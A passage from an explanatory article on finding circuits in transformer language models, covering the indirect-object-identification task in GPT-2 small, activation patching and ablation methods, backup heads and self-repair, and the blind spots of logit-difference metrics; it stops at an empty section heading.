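# Finding circuits in transformer language models, and how far logit-difference metrics can be trusted

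## What a circuit is and how a task is posed

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how such a network arrives at its predictions, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Its best-known object of study is the circuit, a small set of the network's parts and the connections between them that produces, or at least appears to produce, one particular behaviour.

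The term "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used it for a group of features and the weighted connections that join them. They traced, for example, how simpler detectors of lines and curves feed into a vision model's curve detectors. Researchers who apply the idea to text usually work with larger parts, namely the attention heads and MLP layers of a transformer, the design behind almost every current language model.

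### From prompt to probabilities

Circuit researchers usually study GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019 (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Its input is text split into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as common words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ..." has sixteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma.

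The model looks up a vector of several hundred numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, think of the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it equals its starting value plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

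GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one MLP. A head moves information between positions. At position i it computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i, and then adds to the stream the vector

hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W

where xⱼ is the stream's vector at position j and W is a matrix that training has fixed for that head. The weights sum to one. Each depends on how well a "query" vector computed at position i matches a "key" vector computed at position j, while W determines which part of the information at j (the "value") moves across. The heads of one layer run in parallel, so none of them reads another's output from the same layer.

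An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a fixed non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream's vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix U, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Because the vector is a sum, the logits are a sum as well, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out term by term:

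logits = x₀U + Σ (head outputs) U + Σ (MLP outputs) U

For GPT-2 small, the sum has 157 terms: 144 heads, twelve MLPs and the starting vector x₀. A researcher can therefore see how much each component directly raises the score of "Mary" or "John". The split is exact only if one treats the scaling factor in the normalisation step just before U as a constant.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If zₜ is the logit of token t, then

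p(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for a software library that many interpretability researchers use, gives real figures for the prompt about the milk. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, which softmax converts to 70.07% and 4.54%. A gap of 2.74 logits is thus a factor of about fifteen in probability. The runner-up, incidentally, is the word "the", a hair above "John" at 15.38.

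### The model as a graph

Besides contributing directly to the logits, a head in layer 3 can change what a head in layer 9 reads. Because the residual stream is additive, each component reads a sum of earlier outputs. One can therefore draw a line, called an edge, from every component to every later one, however many layers lie between them. Hanna and colleagues define the graph this way, with heads and MLPs as nodes and each node's input as the sum of the outputs that reach it along its edges.

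They count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a number that follows from its architecture. Of these, 31,320 run into the heads (each head has separate query, key and value inputs), 1,014 into the MLPs and 157 into the output. The choice between nodes and edges matters in experiments because altering a node's output sends the altered version to every later component, while altering an edge sends it to only one.

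The nodes of the graph can also be smaller than heads and MLPs. *Zoom In* started from features, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds circuits from single neurons inside the MLPs. Other researchers use features that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activity. Heads and MLPs remain the most common choice, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), and the classic circuits whose templates and scores have been criticized are built from them.

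A circuit is a subgraph made up of nodes and edges that connect the input to the logits. Some definitions are stricter than others. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define it as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Hanna and colleagues require the minimal subgraph that behaves as the whole model does on the task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that the result will vary with the search method. This last definition is closest to what researchers actually find, because nobody can try every subgraph of a graph with 32,491 edges.

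The phrase "responsible for" also combines claims that need different evidence. One is that damaging the components harms the behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) makes this precise by calling a component necessary if replacing its actual output with its average output reduces the model's score on the task to nearly zero. Another is that the components are sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when a researcher disables everything else. Most published scores for circuits measure sufficiency, which researchers call faithfulness.

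Showing that a circuit is sufficient for a task does not show that it is necessary, or vice versa. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and gives the right answer whenever either of them works. Each circuit is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the model can still use the other. In a chain of steps, each step is necessary because removing it ruins the result, but no step could produce the result alone.

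One could know exactly which heads matter and which suffice without knowing what algorithm they carry out. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore treat interpreting the components as separate work, done after the subgraph is found. For the task described below, Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm with three steps: find all the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Such an algorithm also yields predictions about untested sentences. If both names occur twice, for instance, the three steps leave no name to output.

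### How researchers pose a task

Researchers must define a behaviour in measurable terms before they can look for its circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, observe that a task such as "addition" is a human concept with no formal specification, and that it becomes concrete only through the choice of a dataset. In practice, a researcher picks a behaviour, collects prompts that elicit it, fixes the right answer (ideally a single token), pairs each prompt with a corrupted version and chooses a metric. Conmy and colleagues recommend a narrow, clearly defined behaviour, because a search based on a vague one would return a mixture of several circuits.

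The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI, which Wang and colleagues introduced. Two people appear in the first clause, one of them gives something away in the second, and the model has to name the recipient. With A for the recipient and B for the giver, the names can come in two orders, and a third kind of prompt serves as the corrupted version:

| Type | Prompt | Right answer |
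|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| ABC | When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to | none |

(The last letter of ABBA and BABA stands for the answer, which the prompt leaves out.)

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from fifteen templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". They filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and short hand-made lists of places and objects. Every filler is one token long, so the second [B] falls at the same position in every sentence from a given template. Researchers can therefore average activity across those sentences, or swap it between them, without mixing grammatical roles. Single-token names also let them score each answer with one logit.

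If every prompt were ABBA, a head that always copied the first name in the sentence would be right every time, without checking for repetition. Using both name orders prevents this. The TransformerLens notebook also runs each sentence twice, swapping the two people's roles. One reason is that the final normalisation step in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about one logit whatever the sentence, and this bias cancels over the pair.

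Wang and colleagues mainly score the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. A circuit for a behaviour makes sense only if the model shows that behaviour, and GPT-2 small does. Over 100,000 prompts, it ranked the recipient above the giver 99.3% of the time.

The corrupted prompt should remove the one detail the behaviour depends on and leave the rest unchanged. An ABC sentence has the same grammar, place and object as the IOI sentence, with names in the same slots, but no name occurs twice, so no answer is correct. When Wang and colleagues disable a component, they replace its output with its average output over ABC prompts. An average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, because every IOI prompt repeats a name.

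How an experimenter corrupts a sentence affects what the experiment can detect. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John", to "Sally" for example, which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely as answers. A model like GPT-2 processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so everything it computes before the changed word is the same on both prompts. Swapping that part of the computation between the two runs has no effect, so the experiment can't detect what the model does at the first two names. An experiment with ABC prompts can. Miller and colleagues conclude more generally that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on how the experimenter disables the rest of the model. Two studies of "IOI" may therefore involve somewhat different tasks.

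The same recipe covers other behaviours. These four come from Hanna and colleagues:

| Task | Clean prompt | Expected continuation | Corrupted prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | any number from 42 to 99 | start year becomes 1701 | difference in probability |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are, have | The key on the cabinet | difference in probability |
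| Capital–country | Tirana, the capital of | Albania | Brasilia, the capital of | logit difference |
| Gender bias | The nurse said that | she | The man said that | logit difference |

Greater-Than has 58 acceptable answers, so its score is their total probability minus the total probability of the unacceptable ones. In the gender-bias task, the "right" answer is the stereotyped one that the model tends to give.

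Matched pairs take effort to construct. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is why circuit discovery has largely stayed with a few canonical tasks, especially IOI. Much of what researchers believe about circuits in language models therefore rests on short sentences of very similar form.

The remaining questions are how to find the few edges, out of 32,491, that carry out a task, and what a researcher can miss by using templates and a single score. None of the fifteen IOI templates repeats both names, so none tests the case in which the three-step algorithm has no answer. The logit difference compares "Mary" with "John" and ignores "the", which outranked "John" in the example above. Rai and colleagues also point out that the usual procedure returns one circuit for each dataset, on the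 untested assumption that the model handles every prompt in it the same way.

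## Activation patching, ablation and path patching

Nearly every claim that a component belongs to a circuit rests on an intervention, in which a researcher overwrites some of the model's activations during a run and measures how the output changes. Observing the activations isn't enough, because a head may carry information that no later component uses.

### One head, three runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, with both counts starting at zero) helps GPT-2 small complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The usual method is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break into three runs of the model:

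1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt above, and the researcher saves the output of head 9.9 at every position. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is positive.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes a matched prompt in which Mary is the giver: "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to". The right answer is now "John", so "Mary" minus "John" is negative.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at layer 9 the researcher overwrites the output of head 9.9 with the saved one. All later components then compute as usual from the altered residual stream.

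If m is the score, here the logit difference, the share of it that the patch restores is

(m patched − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

A share of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a share of 1 means it restored the full clean score. For example, if the clean run scores 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run −1.5, the head restores 1.5 of the 6-point gap, or a quarter. The share can fall below 0, if the head's clean output pushes towards the wrong name, or rise above 1.

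The researcher repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads and averages each head's effect over many prompts. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits what an experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, whereas patching from an Italian translation finds those that track the language. In IOI, Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the recipient's name to the output, when they corrupted the second mention of the giver. When they instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, they found all three with almost every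 variant of the method.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean value into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric, and use a small made-up circuit to show why.

Heads A and B both feed a component C, and only C affects the output directly. In an AND circuit, C gives the right answer only if A and B both supply the right signal. In an OR circuit, either signal is enough.

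In the AND circuit, C depends on correct signals from both A and B. Corrupting A during a clean run therefore breaks the output, so noising detects A. Denoising misses A because both signals are wrong in a corrupted run, and repairing A still leaves B wrong.

In the OR circuit, corrupting A during a clean run has no effect because B still works, so noising misses A. Restoring A during a corrupted run is enough to make C work, so denoising detects A.

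| Circuit | Corrupt A in a clean run (noising) | Repair A in a corrupted run (denoising) |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | output breaks | no change |
| A OR B | no change | output returns |

The results for B are the same as those for A, and both methods detect C in both circuits.

Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour when everything else is clean, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour when everything else is corrupted. Head A passes only one of these tests in each circuit, so a positive result from one experiment can't establish both properties.

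A component that is "sufficient" in this sense may also depend on other components. Patching in C's clean value restores the output in either circuit, but only because that value already reflects the effects of A and B. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" forward one position and a neuron that combines it with "Peace". Denoising the neuron restores the answer, so someone who stopped there would miss the head that the neuron depends on.

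Real heads are rarely pure AND or OR gates, but researchers can measure how far a head leans toward either. Let N be the drop in score from noising a head, and D the rise from denoising it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that N − D is an interaction effect, meaning it measures how much the head's influence depends on whether the rest of the model is processing clean or corrupted input. If the toy circuit scores 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, N − D for head A is 1 − 0 = +1 under AND and 0 − 1 = −1 under OR.

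On 1,000 IOI prompts, each with an ABC prompt as its corrupted partner, they found that denoising head 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575 while noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The gap of −2.281 makes it a strongly OR-like head. It ranks first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising. Nine other heads, which help to detect that a name occurs twice, show the reverse pattern. All nine are in the top 26 by noising, but only one is by denoising, because their signal is useful only when the heads that rely on it are also working on clean input. (The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task has 26 heads.)

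The two directions agree better when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them is 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swaps the names and 0.509 with ABC prompts. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with ABC prompts is 0.15. The proof explains this pattern because it shows that the interaction can be large only if the corruption substantially changes both the head's output and the activity that bypasses the head, and the later layers respond non-linearly to the combination.

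Choosing similar prompts does not solve the problem, however. With swapped names, noising ranks four of the nine repetition-detecting heads outside the top 26, including one that it ranks second with ABC prompts. Both methods then miss the same part of the mechanism.

### What to put in a component's place

Ablation is a form of patching whose aim is to remove a component's information altogether. The researcher still has to put something in its place. Four choices are common:

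| Method | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros |
| Gaussian noise | adds random numbers to the embeddings of key words, which corrupts whatever the components compute from them |
| Mean ablation | replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts |
| Resample ablation | replaces the output with the one from another prompt |

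A little algebra shows what each of these removes. Write a head's output on prompt p as

h(p) = h̄ + d(p)

where h̄ is its average over all the prompts and d(p) is what is particular to this one. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes d(p) and keeps h̄. Resample ablation replaces d(p) with d(q), the part particular to some other prompt q, and it keeps h̄ too. **Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the prompts, and they leave in place whatever every prompt shares.**

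Wang and colleagues note that their own method, which averages over ABC prompts, erases which name a head is outputting but preserves the fact that it is outputting a name. They also compute a separate average for each sentence template, so anything shared by all sentences from a template survives as well. If a head wrote the same vector on every prompt, mean ablation would change nothing, even if the model could not do the task without that vector.

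*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) shows how much of a behavior can survive resampling. Given a prompt of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number up to 100, GPT-2 small continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Feeding all the attention heads activity from a noise-corrupted prompt lowered this figure to 26.9%, but feeding them activity from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.1%. The heads clearly matter for predicting that a number comes next, but resampling can't show this because a number comes next in every prompt.

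Whether this is a defect depends on the research question. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to know which heads use the value of N, and resampling let them exclude heads that probably just register that N is a number. A researcher who wants to find everything the model needs to produce the behaviour has to account for the shared part in another way.

Zero ablation does delete the shared part, but zero is not a neutral value. Wang and colleagues suggest that later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. A big drop in performance might therefore mean that the head carried important information, or only that removing its output put the model in a state that did not occur in training.

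Gaussian noise has a similar problem. Zhang and Nanda found that on clean IOI prompts, the name movers give on average 0.58 of their attention to the recipient's name. If the prompt is changed so that the other person is the giver, the pattern is the same with the names' roles reversed. Under noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21, so the noise has disrupted how the heads work as well as hiding the answer.

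How a prompt is corrupted affects what patching can find. Restoring the signals from four heads that steer the name movers' attention recovers 104% of the logit difference when the prompt was corrupted by changing a name, but only 49% when it was corrupted with noise. The choice matters even more for factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", where noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL two to five times as high as swapping landmarks did. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence about the cause of these differences tentative, but they recommend swapping words wherever the prompts allow it.

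Mean ablation can also create artificial states, since the average of many outputs may be a vector that no single prompt produces. Resampling instead uses a value that the component computes on some prompt. But the result depends on which prompt is drawn, so one needs to average the results over many draws.

### Nodes, edges and paths

The experiments so far alter whole nodes, which can hide how the effect reaches the output. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a head A that affects the answer and a later head B that reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might write to the output directly while B boosts or dampens the signal. Patching A as a node gives the same result in both cases.

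Patching an edge can separate A's direct effect on the output from its effect through B. A component's input is the sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can compute B's input as usual, subtract A's actual output and add A's output from the other prompt. Only B receives the altered sum. Patching the edge from A to the logits in the same way changes the answer if A writes to the output directly, but not if A acts only through B.

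An edge can still mix several sources, since what A sends to B depends on everything that reached A. Path patching lets a researcher specify the whole route from the input to the output. Wang and colleagues introduced an early version, which altered a head's effect on chosen later heads or on the logits while blocking routes through other heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths. They explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

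G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times in this formula, once for each path through the network. The method then has four steps:

1. Give each occurrence its own label, so that the network becomes f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀. With the same prompt in all four places, it computes exactly what it did before.
2. State a hypothesis about which paths matter, for instance that f₁ makes no use of what f₀ computes. The path through x₃ is then unimportant.
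3. Put the clean prompt into every important path and the corrupted prompt into the others. Here only x₃ changes.
4. Compare the output with that of an ordinary clean run. If the hypothesis is right, they match.

Patching f₀ as a node would change x₁ and x₃ together and could not test this hypothesis.

The score for a hypothesis is 1 minus a ratio: the remaining mismatch, averaged over many pairs of prompts, divided by the mismatch that results when every path in question is corrupted. A perfect explanation scores 100%.

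They tested this on induction, a model's tendency to continue a repeated sequence the way it went the first time. In the textbook account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" attends to the token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads contribute to prediction. Three rounds of adding paths raised the figure to 73.5%.

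A high score would not have shown that the list of paths was complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical parts. Any set that contains a majority of the parts explains the output perfectly, even if it leaves out the rest.

GPT-2 small has too many paths to test them all. In each of its twelve layers, a path can pass through one of twelve heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 options per layer and roughly 10¹⁷ paths in all, even without treating queries, keys and values separately. Researchers therefore patch paths they already suspect matter, often working backwards from the output, while automated methods usually test individual edges instead of whole paths.

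Path patching nevertheless remains one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, according to *APP* (2025), which describes a faster version. Zhang and Nanda's results suggest why. When they patched whole heads on IOI, every head they detected belonged to the known circuit, but they missed many of the circuit's other heads. They concluded that recovering the full circuit takes path patching and much manual inspection.

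The choice of unit matters again when a researcher tests the finished circuit. The researcher can preserve only the selected edges, or every outgoing edge of the components they start from. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that preserving all the outgoing edges overstates how accurate the selected edges are.

### Backup behaviour

Removing part of a model often changes how the rest behaves, although the interventions above assume it doesn't. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

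McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. On factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer with outputs from 15 other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer than it had in the intact model. They called this the Hydra effect. The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the paper's estimate that later layers make up for about 70% of the loss.

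Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, study single heads on ordinary text. They compare a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with how far that logit falls when they replace the head's output with one from unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

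Across a million tokens, they found such self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount of self-repair for a given head varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head than with it.

Some self-repair comes from the model's final normalization rather than from backup heads. Before computing its logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. A head that supports the correct answer usually pushes the stream in roughly the same direction as other components do, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which increases the remaining components' effect on the logits. A 2% increase adds 0.3 to a logit of 15. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Zero ablation tends to trigger it most. For one head in a small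 model, on the tokens where that head mattered most, the divisor shrank 100% of the time under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling.

Removing one component at a time therefore understates the importance of both the main head and its backup. Removing the main head has less effect because other components compensate, and removing the backup has little effect while the main head is still working.

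Adding up the effects of noising single heads also does not predict the effect of noising several together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

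In July 2026, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proposed a way to search for backups directly. The researcher first chooses a set S of main heads. For every other head u, the method then measures the effect of removing u twice, once with S in place and once with S already gone, and takes the difference:

score(u) = E(z_S − z_S+u) − E(z_none − z_u)

Here z is all the model's logits after the researcher removes the heads in the subscript. E measures the size of a change in those logits by its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A head scores about zero if removing it has no effect, or has an equally large effect with and without S. A backup head scores high because removing it has a larger effect once S is gone.

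They prove that the second measurement is sometimes necessary. A perfectly idle backup head and a useless head can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same effect when removed from the intact model, so no score based only on those quantities can distinguish them. In GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S, scoring the other 141 heads takes 284 passes over the prompts, including two that all the heads share.

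When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers on their IOI prompts, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. They then tested whether their score could identify the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had listed. With their score, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score that used only the intact model. Scoring each head by its effect after the removal, without subtracting its effect before, gave 75.8%.

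The result depended on which heads were removed. When other sets of three heads at similar depth were removed, with similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, a little worse than guessing.

To test whether the top eight heads carried out the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and held those eight heads at their original outputs so that they could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread between trials. The researchers also compared the effect of removing the name movers on the full model and on a circuit without backups. The two effects differed by 0.47 logits, and adding the top eight heads to the circuit reduced the gap to 0.24.

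The method needs a starting set of main heads, so it can extend a circuit but not find one from scratch. A simpler score, which measures how much each head's direct effect on the two names changes, did even better on IOI, at 97.1%, but it requires knowing in advance which two answers to compare.

The results outside IOI are weaker. In eight other models, adding the heads the method selected improved an induction circuit more than adding random heads did. But the selected heads beat the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. Across twelve further tests on several mechanisms in GPT-2 small and other settings, the scores agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

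The list of backups that served as the answer key is also in some doubt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four of the eight heads that most resemble name movers, and found that three have about the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the name movers are present. Among the other documented backups, head 10.2 does act as a backup, with its effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight by how strongly they affected the output after the removal, not by how much that effect had grown, so the list could include heads that had been contributing all along.

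## What the logit difference measures and what it misses

Nearly all the effects reported above are changes in logit difference, and a different metric could have ranked the same heads differently. Researchers have good mathematical reasons for using the logit difference, but the same mathematics shows which changes in a model's output do not affect it.

### Why researchers use it

For an IOI prompt whose right answer is "Mary", the logit difference is

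LD = z_Mary − z_John

It converts directly into a ratio of probabilities. Softmax divides exp(z) by the same total S for every token, so S cancels:

log(p_Mary / p_John) = log[(exp(z_Mary) / S) / (exp(z_John) / S)] = z_Mary − z_John

Each extra unit of logit difference multiplies the ratio of the two names' probabilities by e, about 2.7. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on the prompts of Wang and colleagues, which corresponds to the recipient's name being about 35 times as probable as the giver's.

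The logit difference is also nearly linear in the final residual stream. Let r be the stream's vector at the last position, s the number by which the final normalisation divides it, and d the "Mary" column of the unembedding matrix minus the "John" column. Then

LD = (r · d) / s + constant

The constant is the model's bias toward one name over the other, which is the same for every sentence. With s held at its value for a given prompt, adding a vector c to the stream always adds c · d / s to the score. The effect of the same vector on a probability, however, depends on all the other logits.

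### Splitting the score among components

The final stream is the sum of the starting vector and every component's output, so the logit difference is also a sum, to which a component with output c contributes c · d / s. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

In a made-up model, the stream has only two numbers, d is (10, −5), the constant is zero, and the normalisation divides the stream by its length. The final stream is (8, 6), which has length 10.

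| Component | Output | Output · d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 1) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Head A | (5, 2) | 40 | 4.0 |
| Head B | (0, 2) | −10 | −1.0 |
| MLP | (2, 1) | 15 | 1.5 |
| Total | (8, 6) | 50 | 5.0 |

Head A seems to supply 4 of the 5 units of logit difference, while head B pushes towards the wrong name. But subtracting head A's output lowers the logit difference by only 3, from 5 to 2. The subtraction leaves a stream of (3, 4), which has length 5, so the normalisation divides by 5 instead of 10 and the other contributions double from 1 to 2. The same rescaling accounts for part of self-repair.

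Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. On 1,000 stretches of ordinary text, they compared each GPT-2 small head's attributed contribution to the correct token's logit with the actual change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output and let the normalisation readjust. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. The discrepancy disappeared after they fine-tuned the model to use a fixed divisor instead of a variable one. These figures concern single logits on general text, so the error for a logit difference between two names could be larger or smaller.

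Direct logit attribution also leaves out everything a component does through later components. A head that detects the repeated name may write nothing along d and still determine the answer by changing where the name movers attend. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) found a clear example in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which looks for the circuits that predict whether a person or an inanimate thing comes next. In all four models they studied, the first MLP was among the most important components but contributed little directly to the models' preference. The largest direct contributions came mostly from later MLPs.

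A more deceptive error arises when a later component removes what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented this in a language model with four layers. To track how much of a head's output b survives in the stream a, they computed

(a · b) / (b · b)

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. The output of head 0.2 stayed near 1 until layer 2, where six of the eight heads wrote roughly its negative. By the median, they removed 91% of it. The removal mostly stopped when the researchers hid head 0.2's output from the value inputs of the layer 2 heads, which shows that these heads were responding to it.

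In such a case, direct logit attribution assigns a large contribution to the early head and a large opposite contribution to the later heads, although little of the vector reaches the output. On sampled text, the layer 2 heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution on average.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts that exploit this. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", which it prefers to "top" by 1.07 logits, and direct logit attribution attributes a substantial part of that preference to head 0.2. They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its attributed contribution barely changed, so the head could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard. Three other prompts gave the same result. When they did the same to other heads with high scores, the attributions changed sharply, as expected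 of heads that use the prompt.

The authors picked the four answers because these tokens align with the head's usual output, so the examples show that the error can occur but don't measure how often. They recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, which lets spurious contributions cancel, and checking attributions with activation patching.

### Changes the score cannot register

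Even a perfectly measured logit difference uses only two of the roughly 50,000 logits that GPT-2 small produces. Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the". The first row below shows a model that completes the IOI sentence well. In the second row, the logits for both names are 5 lower and the logit for "the" is 5 higher. Each of the last two rows shows the second row with one further change.

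| Change | Logits (Mary, John, the) | LD | p(Mary) | log p(Mary) | KL from first row | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15, 12, 10 | 3 | 0.946 | −0.05 | 0 | Mary |
| Names down 5, "the" up 5 | 10, 7, 15 | 3 | 0.007 | −5.01 | 4.89 | the |
| Then Mary up 2 | 12, 7, 15 | 5 | 0.047 | −3.05 | 3.04 | the |
| Or John down 2 | 10, 5, 15 | 5 | 0.007 | −5.01 | 4.98 | the |

(KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, explained below.)

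Between the first two rows, the model goes from almost always answering "Mary" to almost never doing so, while the logit difference stays at 3. A short piece of algebra shows why:

p(Mary) = p(Mary or John) × 1 / (1 + exp(−LD))

The second factor is Mary's share of the probability that goes to the two names, and it is 95% in both rows. The first factor is how strongly the model expects either of the two names at all. It falls from 0.994 to 0.007, and the logit difference contains no information about it. **The logit difference measures how a model chooses between two names, not why it expects a name.**

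The logit difference ignores a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which can be an advantage. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a hypothetical head should not count as part of the IOI circuit because, although it is important for completing the sentence, it does not help to identify the indirect object. The probability of "Mary" would still reflect the head's effect. Whether the head should be excluded depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the choice of name or the whole completion. The same question arises with mean and resample ablation.

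The last two rows show that the logit difference also doesn't distinguish raising "Mary" from lowering "John". Either change, by 2, increases it from 3 to 5. Raising "Mary" makes it seven times as likely, but lowering "John" barely affects the probability of "Mary", because "John" was already unlikely and the little probability it loses is split between the other two tokens.

In activation patching, a patch can improve the logit difference by damaging the model. Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 3, and the corrupted run gives "Mary" 12 and "John" 15, a difference of −3. A patch that disrupts the model and lowers both logits to 10 raises the difference to 0. By the usual formula, the patch has restored half of the behaviour, even though the logit of "Mary" has fallen and the two names are now equally likely. Plotting the two logits separately would show that both fell.

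### What other scores detect

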